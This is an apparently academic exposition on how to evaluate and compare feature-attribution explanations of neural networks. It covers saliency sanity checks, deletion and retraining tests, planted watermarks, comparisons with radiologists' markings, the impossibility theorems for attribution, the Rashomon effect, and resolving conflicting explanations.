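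For a digit that covers a fifth of the image, the correlation between the two maps is 0.98 when signs are ignored. When signs are included, it is about 0, provided that positive and negative slopes are equally likely. A correlation of 0.98 would therefore show only that both maps are of the same digit.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in their signs and still showed the digit clearly, so an analyst could easily mistake them for explanations of a working network.

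Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that a map can stay the same for an innocent reason. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights it, and the map for a random network may do so too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The task is a confounder here, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose averaging over tasks:

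effect of the network on the map of *x* = Σ Pr(task | *x*) × (map for the network trained on that task − map for the random network).

If the effect is clearly different from zero, the method does respond to the network. They designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
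- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit.
- They paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, so that only the espresso determined the label.

Guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. On the last two tasks, both it and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps, so their results show that the method can respond to what a network has learned, but not how reliably it does so.

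The two papers are compatible. On the ordinary photographs that Adebayo and colleagues used, guided backpropagation would have produced nearly the same map if the network had learned nothing, so the map was no help in understanding the network. The method may still be useful for other tasks. Passing the tests is even weaker evidence than failing them. A method that turned a network's weights into random speckle would pass both tests, because the speckle would change with the weights.

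### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, the tester removes features in the order an explanation ranks them and records the output score after each removal. An early, steep fall supports the explanation. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the highest-ranked features first, so an early, steep rise supports the explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both tests along with RISE, and summarised each curve by the area under it.

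On the small network, the two tests rank the methods differently. Every order starts and ends at the same scores, so only the two steps in between matter:

| Ranking | Scores after one and two deletions | Average (lower is better) | Scores after one and two insertions | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: *x*₃, then the others | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4, 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients: *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ | 1.4, 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4 | 1.2 |
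| Shapley values: *x*₁ and *x*₂, then *x*₃ | 1.4, 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 |

Integrated Gradients comes last on deletion and first on insertion. Because *x*₁ and *x*₂ can replace each other, lowering the score means deleting both, while raising it means inserting one of them and then *x*₃. No single ranking can put the features in the best order for both tests. The tests differ in the same way as necessary and sufficient masks, so choosing a test amounts to choosing between those two kinds of mask.

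The point at which the test stops can also matter: on Ancona and colleagues' handwritten zero, the leading method changed after about 20 pixels.

Real images add another problem. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the output score may fall for that reason alone. A ranking can then do well by picking the pixels whose replacement most disrupts the network's output, even if the original prediction didn't depend on them. Changing the replacement can change the result, as it did for the satellite radar images and for the language models in *ICE*.

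Deletion tests can also reward a method for highlighting features that are unrelated to the label. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) discusses such features, called suppressors, which a model uses to remove noise from other features. Suppose *x*₁ is a signal of disease plus glare from the camera, and *x*₂ is the glare alone. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂. If the signal is 1 and the glare is 2, the output is 3 − 2 = 1, and setting *x*₂ to zero changes it to 3. The test correctly shows that the model uses *x*₂. But a doctor who took *x*₂ for a sign of disease would be mistaken, because the amount of glare doesn't depend on whether the patient is sick.

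### Removing features and retraining

A score can fall after a deletion because the network has lost information or because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because this network has learned from such images, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information, and a larger fall indicates a better ranking.

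On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a model retrained with a random 90% of the pixels replaced still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% on intact images. Without retraining, a tester could easily have concluded that those pixels were essential. Pixel rankings from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random ones, and averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants beat random rankings, one that squares the slopes before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

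The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. For the classifier that relied on snow to identify a wolf, the correct map highlights the snow. If we remove the snow from every image and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the animals and be just as accurate, so the correct map would score poorly on ROAR. ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when the chosen pixels are removed, but the original network may never have used that information or may have had other sources for it.

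Removing pixels can also add information. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7, replacing them with grey leaves a grey 7, which the new network can still read. The map would then get a poor score because it marked the digit exactly. So a method that does no better than chance on ROAR is a poor guide to which pixels are needed to learn the task, but its maps may still describe the original network correctly.

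### Disagreement among the tests

Researchers have also compared the tests with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues applied several faithfulness measures to explanations of classifiers for tabular data. The measures disagreed, which left no clear way to choose the most faithful explanation.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, the LATEC benchmark, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They evaluated 17 methods with 20 metrics on several network architectures and on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, 7,560 combinations in total. The metrics disagreed often enough to make a ranking based on only a few of them unreliable. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the metrics cover robustness and simplicity as well as faithfulness. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients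 over many baselines, performed best overall.

Combining many metrics protects against a researcher picking the one that favours a preferred method. But the winner still depends on which metrics are combined. If we average the ranks from the two tests on the small network, Shapley values win with a first and a second place. If we added a second insertion test with the same outcome as the first, Integrated Gradients would tie with Shapley values.

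### Planted answers

Researchers can come closer to a known answer by building it into the data, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. In a well-known example from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that such maps can expose a network's shortcuts. Clark and colleagues built watermarks into their own data to test whether the maps would have highlighted one anyway.

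They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained separate networks on three versions of them. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so the watermark was unrelated to the label. The third version had no watermarks. They measured performance by the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.92 on confounded images but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so they relied on the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

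For each map, Clark and colleagues then computed the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = average absolute score of the pixels in the watermark's position / average absolute score of all pixels.

If the maps reflect what a network has learned, this value should be much higher for the confounded networks. Instead, it was around 2 for all three kinds of network when the test image had a watermark, and around 1 when it didn't. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so a value of 2 means it gets about 24% of the importance in the image.

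The next table shows how much of the variation in RIW the two factors explain for the confounded and balanced networks. The last two rows are controls that don't use the network.

| Method | Whether the image has a watermark | Whether the network had reason to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 70% | 3% |
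| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |
| The image's own pixel values | 51% | 0% |

The watermark got slightly more importance in maps of the confounded networks, but far too little for anyone to tell from a map which kind of network they had. It got the most importance in maps of networks that had never seen a watermark. In a second experiment, on animals and vehicles, brightening an image raised the importance of its lightness for every method except deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), regardless of what the network had learned about lightness.

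Clark and colleagues conclude that the visual salience of a structure drives attributions more than its relevance to the task. One of their checks suggests a narrower explanation for some methods, which is how far pixel values are from a baseline of zero. They reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values, and retrained the networks, which performed just as well. GradientSHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation then gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, as did Integrated Gradients in most settings. The reversal changed the watermark's distance from the baseline but left it just as visible to a person. Distance from the baseline also explains why these methods can't highlight a black ball. Deconvolution and the αβ version of relevance propagation kept highlighting the watermark, so edges probably affect their attributions more.

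The study has other limits. It used absolute scores, which discarded the signs, and the signs changed most in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. It covered one type of network and left out occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM. Some of the importance given to the watermark may also have been faithful. A balanced network may use the watermark's pixels as a suppressor, to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. A watermark can also disturb the output of a network trained without watermarks, and these networks did perform worse on watermarked images. But these possibilities don't help someone who wants to use the maps to find shortcuts, because the maps were nearly the same whether or not a network used the watermark as a shortcut.

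The results also make agreement between methods less reassuring. All five methods agreed about the watermark on a balanced network, so anyone who ran them could have wrongly concluded that the network was using it to recognise dogs. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, treats agreement between gradient-based and attention-based maps as more trustworthy than any single map. That is sound only when the methods fail for unrelated reasons.

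### Comparison with experts

Medical researchers often test the plausibility of heat maps by comparing them with regions that radiologists have marked. A map that highlights a chest tube instead of the disease would fail this test but may still be accurate, because the network may have learned to rely on the tube, which is a sign that doctors have already found a problem.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions in chest X-rays (Harvard Medical School, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*). The average overlap with the reference regions was 24% worse than the human benchmark (AuntMinnie, *Solving the 'black box'*), and Grad-CAM was furthest behind on small findings and those with complex shapes. Part of that gap may come from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which can't trace a small lesion even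 if the network relied only on that lesion.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses an easier criterion, whether the map's highest point falls inside the marked region. For 520 findings, the highest point fell inside the region 57.5% of the time with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point placed it inside the region 88.8% of the time. At one hospital, the convolutional network's maps met the criterion for 96.4% of enlarged hearts. But the heart is large and in much the same place in every patient, so a map could meet the criterion without responding to the particular image.

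A 2026 study from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad checked for this problem by comparing heat maps from four vision-language models, which take both images and text, with radiologists' markings. According to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the maps on typical cases were no more accurate than templates showing where each disease usually appears. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, located the disease in a way that depended on the image, but only on atypical cases. The maps also became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information from the input, according to The New Indian Express. That fits the results on typical cases, because a model given the diagnosis can place the highlight where the disease usually appears.

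In the same study, two radiologists also rated the maps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped most with the marked regions, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma's. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful to a doctor, who also needs to examine the tissue around a lesion to see how far the disease extends. Testing for agreement with experts can therefore favor different models, depending on whether the experts draw regions in advance or judge the finished maps.

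How overlap is measured can affect the result just as much. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, found that one method's highest-scoring point fell inside the radiologists' region in 44–51% of cases, but no method placed more than 22% of its total score there.

When a map fails such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the problem lies in the network or the map. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention heat maps from a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They rated 31 as complete failures, mostly because the maps highlighted pacemaker leads and other bright hardware instead of the disease. The model may have learned to use the hardware as a shortcut, since patients who have it are often sicker. Or the maps may have highlighted the hardware just because it is bright and sharp, as they did with the watermarks.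 Radiologists' drawings can't distinguish between these explanations, but training a second model on data in which the hardware is unrelated to urgency could.

### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that many methods for interpreting neural networks return convincing explanations even when the network's weights are random. It compares this weakness to that of a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time appeared to find parts of the brain that responded to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

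The proposed remedy is a statistical test. The researcher first chooses a number *T* that measures how well an explanation fits. For attribution methods, Méloux and colleagues suggest the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the features. The researcher then applies the same method to *B* random networks with the same architecture and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks whose *T* is at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

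A low *p* means random networks rarely produce such a good fit. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random networks. The words themselves contain much of the information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. If the researchers had compared the probes only with guessing, they would have attributed the effect of this information to BERT's training.

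The test works well for claims about what a network has learned, but less well for judging whether an attribution is faithful, because even a random network's output depends on some features more than others. Suppose *T* is the correlation between a method's scores and the effects of removing features one at a time. Occlusion scores are those effects, so *T* is 1 for the trained network and for every random one. This makes *p* equal to (1 + *B*)/(*B* + 1) = 1, the worst possible result, even though the scores describe the effects perfectly. The choice of *T* also raises the earlier problem again, because deletion, insertion and overlap with a radiologist's drawing would each give a different *p*.

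Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, for example by repeating the analysis with other random seeds, data samples and settings. This shows whether the explanation holds beyond a single run. More samples can't help when several explanations fit equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. Their example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Descriptions that include only A, only B or both all reproduce every output. The first two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest description doesn't settle which is right.

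In such cases, they recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, or finding an experiment that distinguishes them. Here, forcing each unit to 0 in turn while the input is 1 is enough to distinguish them. The output stays at 1 both times. The descriptions with only A or only B each wrongly predict 0 when their one unit is off, while the description with both units predicts both results correctly.

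## Can one attribution method answer every question about a model?

No single attribution method can answer every question about a model, because two models can receive identical attributions even though their outputs change in opposite ways when a feature changes. Someone who sees only the attributions can't tell which of the two models they came from. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, two common properties that Integrated Gradients and SHAP both have.

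### One score for every slope

A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and choose any number *s* for

*f*(*x*) = (2 − *s*)*x* − (2 − 2*s*) × ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

Up to 0.5 the ReLU returns zero and the slope is 2 − *s*. Beyond 0.5 the slope is *s*. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, whatever *s* is:

| *s* | Output at 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 1 (the input) | At 1.1 |
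|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1, so Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give 1 for all three models. Suppose the output is a credit score and the feature is an applicant's savings. Saving a little more would raise the credit score under the first model, leave it unchanged under the second and lower it under the third, but the applicant would get the same explanation each time.

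The small network has the same problem: *x*₁ gets a score of 0.667 from Integrated Gradients, although its slope at the input is 0.

A score of 0 is also hard to interpret. The function −*x* + 2 × ReLU(*x* − 0.5) falls to −0.5 halfway between baseline and input and then rises back to 0, so the feature's score is 0 even though the output is rising at the input. If the feature were an applicant's age, an auditor might wrongly conclude from the 0 that the model does not use age.

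### What the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues ask how the output behaves when one feature varies within some distance δ of its actual value and the others stay fixed. The user has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", from the attributions alone. Two rates measure how well this works. The true positive rate is the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise, and the true negative rate is the probability of answering "falls" when it falls. (Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity, but "sensitivity" already has another meaning in work on attribution.) Each rate refers to the worst case over all the models under consideration. The theorem is that

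true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate.

A user who ignores the attributions and randomly answers "rises" with probability *q* gets rates of exactly *q* and 1 − *q*, so in the worst case the attributions are no better than random guessing.

With many baselines, completeness refers to the average output over them. Linearity matters for models that add up separate functions of single features, where each feature's score must equal the score its function would get alone. The class of models must also be rich enough to include functions that behave in a chosen way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this because they can represent any continuous piecewise linear function.

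The proof generalises the one-feature example:

1. Take one function of the chosen feature that rises near the input and another that falls.
2. Bend each function away from the input until both have the same difference between their value at the input and their average value over the baselines.
3. Add the same functions of the remaining features to both, which gives two complete models.
4. By linearity and completeness, the two models now have the same score for every feature.
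5. The user sees identical scores and so answers "rises" with the same probability *q* for both. That answer is right with probability *q* for the first model and 1 − *q* for the second, so the worst-case rates can't exceed these values.

The second step requires some of the baselines to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, because otherwise there would be nowhere to bend the functions. The class of models also matters. If the user knows that the model is linear, they can remove the uncertainty by dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline, which gives the slope.

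### Agreement doesn't make the answer right

The theorem is about attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Some readers have misread it as showing that good properties of attribution methods conflict, or that methods are bound to disagree. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist".

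In the models built for the proof, every complete and linear method returns the same scores, so the theorem doesn't imply that methods disagree either. An analyst who ran several of these methods on the third model in the table would get a score of 1 from each. That score is correct about the feature's contribution, but it doesn't show that increasing the feature lowers the output. Agreement between methods therefore doesn't show that they answer the user's question.

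The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and in this example it returns *s* exactly. It has the opposite weakness. The function

*f*(*x*) = (2*c* − 1)*x* + (2 − 2*c*) × ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

has a slope of 1 at the input for every *c*, while the feature's contribution is *c*, which can be any number. A user can't work out the contribution from the slope or the slope from the contribution. Reporting both would answer both questions, but then the explanation consists of two different measurements and the reader still has to know which one to use.

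### How often the answer is wrong

The theorem describes a worst case, which may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed a simple class of models and proved that complete and linear methods get the sign of the local effect wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

A short calculation shows how rates like these can arise. Divide the line from the baseline to the input into *n* equal pieces, and draw the slope on each piece independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. The attribution has the sign of the average slope, but a small change at the input depends only on the last slope. The two have opposite signs with probability

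arccos(1/√*n*)/π,

which is 0.25 for two pieces, 0.33 for four and 0.40 for ten, and approaches 0.5 as *n* grows. The more often a model bends on the way from the baseline, the less its total change reveals about what happens at the end.

Trained networks aren't random zigzags, so this calculation can't establish how they behave. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* provides better evidence, from experiments on eight datasets with ten trained networks for each. The experiments tested whether attributions could reveal a network's behaviour near an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

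The image results are worse than the theorem requires, since the theorem doesn't cover the simpler methods. One possible reason is that pixel slopes can fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in pixel values, the problem SmoothGrad addresses. The slopes would then be a poor guide to the effect of any change large enough to see.

These results show that people shouldn't use contributions to predict local changes, not that SHAP or Integrated Gradients miscalculated them. People often make such predictions when they look for spurious features (ones a model shouldn't rely on) or offer recourse (advice on what a person could change to get a different decision).

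### Asking the model directly

Once the question is precise, answering it may not require an attribution method. Running the three one-feature models at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to tell them apart. As a general approach, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, and computing the answer from the outputs.

The model's output could still change unexpectedly between the chosen inputs, so a guarantee requires a limit on how fast it can change. If the slope never exceeds 3 in size and the evaluations are 0.01 apart, the output at any point in between is within 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 of the output at the nearest evaluated point. Without such a limit, no finite number of evaluations would be enough to be certain of the output at the points in between.

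Bilodeau and colleagues prove that about 20,000 evaluations are sufficient under their conditions. That takes little compute for a small network on tabular data but a lot for a large language model, especially compared with Integrated Gradients, which usually needs no more than 300 steps. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Integrated Gradients doesn't answer this question at any number of steps. Direct evaluation requires the user to know what to ask, so an attribution map can still be useful for finding a feature worth testing.

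### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask the broader question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the output it explains. They start with the class of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. Learning the output for the input *x*₀ rules out functions with a different output there, and learning the explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if learning it makes the remaining class less flexible.

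Their measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a class can fit random labels:

*R*ₙ = E[max over *g* of (1/*n*) × Σ σᵢ*g*(*x*ᵢ)].

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are random inputs, each σᵢ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and *g* ranges over the class. If outputs are limited to the range −1 to 1, a class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a class with only one function has 0.

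An explanation can eliminate some functions without being informative in this sense. The results depend heavily on what the user knows beforehand:

| Explanation | Informative if the user knows only that the model is | Not informative if the user knows only that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A function whose slopes are limited in size and in how fast they change | Any differentiable function |
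| SHAP | A decision tree of limited depth | A decision tree of any depth |
| Rule that holds without exception | A decision tree of any depth | – |
| Closest input with a different label | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | – |

The proof for the gradient alters a function in a region around *x*₀ small enough to contain none of the *n* random inputs. This gives the function whatever gradient is needed at *x*₀ without changing how well it fits the random labels, so the user learns nothing about those labels from the gradient. This is consistent with the gradient's success in the one-feature example. The slope at *x*₀ is correct, but unless the user knows how far it holds, it may apply to no other input of interest.

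SHAP is harder to dismiss because it averages the model's output over large parts of the data. Günther and colleagues use the version with marginal masking, whose scores at *x*₀ depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with *x*₀. A deep enough tree can fit the random labels with leaves small enough to avoid all those inputs. The result holds even for sums of deep one-feature trees, where each feature's SHAP score is its own tree's output minus that tree's average. If the function can jump anywhere between an income of 40,000 and 40,001, a correct score for the first doesn't reveal the score for the second.

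The last two rows of the table succeed for a different reason, which is that each covers a whole region of inputs. An anchor does this with a rule such as "everyone with an income above 50,000 and no missed payments is approved." The closest counterfactual, meaning the most similar input with a different label, does it by guaranteeing that no closer input has a different label. Common weaker forms of both lose this advantage. An anchor with exceptions is not informative for trees of any depth, and programs that search for counterfactuals usually return one that is close but not provably the closest.

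The positive result for the gradient also indicates how much a user can infer from it. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then after a step of size *r* along one feature the output is

*f*(*x*₀) + slope × *r*, give or take β*r*²/2.

With β = 2, the margin is 0.01 for a step of 0.1 but 1 for a step of 1. When β = 0, the function is linear and the gradient determines it completely. As β grows without limit, the gradient stops being informative. A ReLU network's slope jumps at kinks, so the network doesn't meet this condition as it stands. Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are informative for differentiable functions with limited slopes if each gradient comes with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated radius.

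They assume exact calculations and consider one explanation at a time. Their definition establishes only whether an explanation contains any information, not how much, so an informative explanation might still be useless in practice. They conclude that current explanations of single decisions are hard to defend for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer can show that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

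One could object that people ask for an explanation to understand one decision, not to reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods examine the model on other inputs, so their results should contain information about its behaviour there. The objection still has some force, because a SHAP score exactly measures a feature's average contribution. The negative results also assume that an auditor knows almost nothing about the model. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, and a gradient might be quite informative for one of these if the auditor could verify the curvature.

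### Explanations of equally accurate models

Several studies from 2026 report that explanations change when someone trains another model on the same data. They concern the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are about equally accurate. These studies apply the same method to different models, so their results neither confirm nor extend the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value in the data. The models *f* = *x*₁ and *f* = *x*₂ then give the same output for every case in the data. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The explanations differ between the models because each model uses a different feature.

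Caraker and colleagues formalize this situation in a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the model, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it orders every pair of features, which is different from requiring scores to add up to the output. No ranking can have all three properties when two equally good models rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, because a faithful and complete ranking would have to change between the models. A ranking that allows ties can avoid the contradiction by leaving the pair unordered. In their survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable under retraining in 68%.

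In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured the effect for individual predictions, training four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 tables. SHAP scores were compared only for cases that all five models had labelled alike. Of 93,510 comparisons between two models, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On census data about income, one tree-based model's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Only the second explanation would alert an auditor looking for sex discrimination, though each could be faithful to its own model.

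The study attributes the differences to the type of model, but its evidence for this is uneven. Two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, barely higher than the 0.509 to 0.525 for models of different types. In a control experiment, retraining the tree-based model XGBoost with another random seed gave a correlation of exactly 1.000 with no variation. XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so retraining probably just reproduced the same model. The models also gave the same labels but different output scores, and their average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%.

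Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. They used gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation to find each network's top features, and compared these between pairs of accurate networks that predicted the same class. For tabular data, the top features generally overlapped least when the initial weights differed. The source of randomness mattered less for images.

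Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks use different mechanisms. If exact Integrated Gradients scores differ for the same input and baseline, the networks must be different functions, but the difference may lie on the path between baseline and input, where no real data occur. High overlap doesn't prove that networks behave alike near the input either, since the three one-feature models have identical scores.

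Estimation error can also look like a difference between models. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of retraining a model with the effect of rerunning SHAP on the same model with a different sample of 100 background rows. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two small tables, with 392 and 988 rows, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on two tables with about 45,000 rows each. With only one SHAP run per model, a difference between the explanations of two models retrained on a large table may therefore be mostly sampling noise.

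## What can be done when two explanations conflict?

Finding out what each method measured and then testing the disputed features on the model is more reliable than trusting the method one knows best, which is what most people do. Researchers have also tried to make explanations agree by averaging them, retraining the model or dividing the data into regions, but explanations can become more alike without becoming more faithful.

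### How people choose

Krishna and colleagues followed their interviews with an online study of 25 other people, about half from universities and half from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, and the two charts in each pair used different methods to explain the same prediction of the COMPAS neural network. Participants thought the charts mostly disagreed in 50% of answers and completely disagreed in another 18%. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most, so the charts for a typical defendant would probably have disagreed more.

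Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which explanation they would rely on, and answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of its disagreements. Each method appeared in 5 of the 15 possible pairs, so each of these two percentages is based on roughly 40 answers, but the gap between them is too large to be sampling error.

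About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third concerned which chart fitted their intuition. In another 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Some reasons were sound, such as one participant's point that the gradient need not hold except very close to the input. But people who choose by intuition are judging how plausible a chart looks, and this can hide a problem. In one pair, gradient times input gave importance only to sensitive features such as age and race, which a participant recognised as a possible sign of bias. Anyone who preferred the other chart because it looked more reasonable could have missed that.

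One participant who answered "it depends" gave a better reason than any of these. They said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with some baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to the input.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about their everyday work. Of the 19 who used explanation methods and answered these questions, 14 had seen methods disagree. Seven of the 14 followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of the 14 people. Measuring faithfulness also requires choosing a measure, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that these measures also disagree with each other.

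### Finding the source of a conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for checking whether two explanations are comparable. The first three steps below follow that protocol, and the last two add the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

1. Check that both methods explain the same output score, use the same features and display their scores in the same way.
2. Compare the baselines and the masking. If they differ, rerun one method with the other's settings.
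3. Estimate the sampling error by rerunning each method with more samples and different random seeds.
4. State what you want to know as a change to the input.
5. Make that change and run the model.

Sarpong and Commey would report a substantive disagreement only if the explanations still differ after the third step.

Suppose one analyst has occlusion scores of (0, 0, 0.4) for the small network and another has Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Both analysts explain the same output, use the same three features and replace missing features with zeros, so the first two steps don't remove the conflict.

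The third step matters if the second analyst estimated the Shapley values from random orders. The estimate for *x*₁ is the fraction of orders in which *x*₁ comes before *x*₂, while the estimate for *x*₃ is always 0.4. With 10 orders, *x*₃ scores higher than one of the other two features in 34% of runs. With 100 orders, this happens in 3.5% of runs. An analyst who ran the estimate once with 10 orders could easily report a ranking that a second run would reverse. Here we know the exact values, and the two explanations still conflict.

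Here are some questions the analysts might have meant to ask, with the model's answers:

| Question | Change to the input | Output score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score depend on *x*₁ alone? | Turn *x*₁ off | 1.4, unchanged | No |
| Is *x*₁ enough for a score of 1? | Turn *x*₂ and *x*₃ off | 1.0 | Yes |
| Do *x*₁ and *x*₂ matter together? | Turn both off | 0.4, down by 1.0 | Yes |
| Does *x*₃ matter? | Turn *x*₃ off | 1.0, down by 0.4 | Yes |

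The first answer explains why the occlusion score of *x*₁ is 0. The third explains why the Shapley values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ add up to 1.0, which the Shapley rule splits equally between them. The analysts learn more from the answers together than from either set of scores, because the answers show that *x*₁ and *x*₂ can replace each other.

Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ twice as much as *x*₂ because the two features affect the score differently when they are only partly on. With everything else off, raising *x*₁ to 0.5 already brings the score to 1, while raising *x*₂ to 0.5 brings it only to 0.5. This difference matters if the features are quantities such as doses. If they can only be present or absent, like words in a sentence, the network never receives a half-present feature, so the analyst has little reason to prefer the unequal split.

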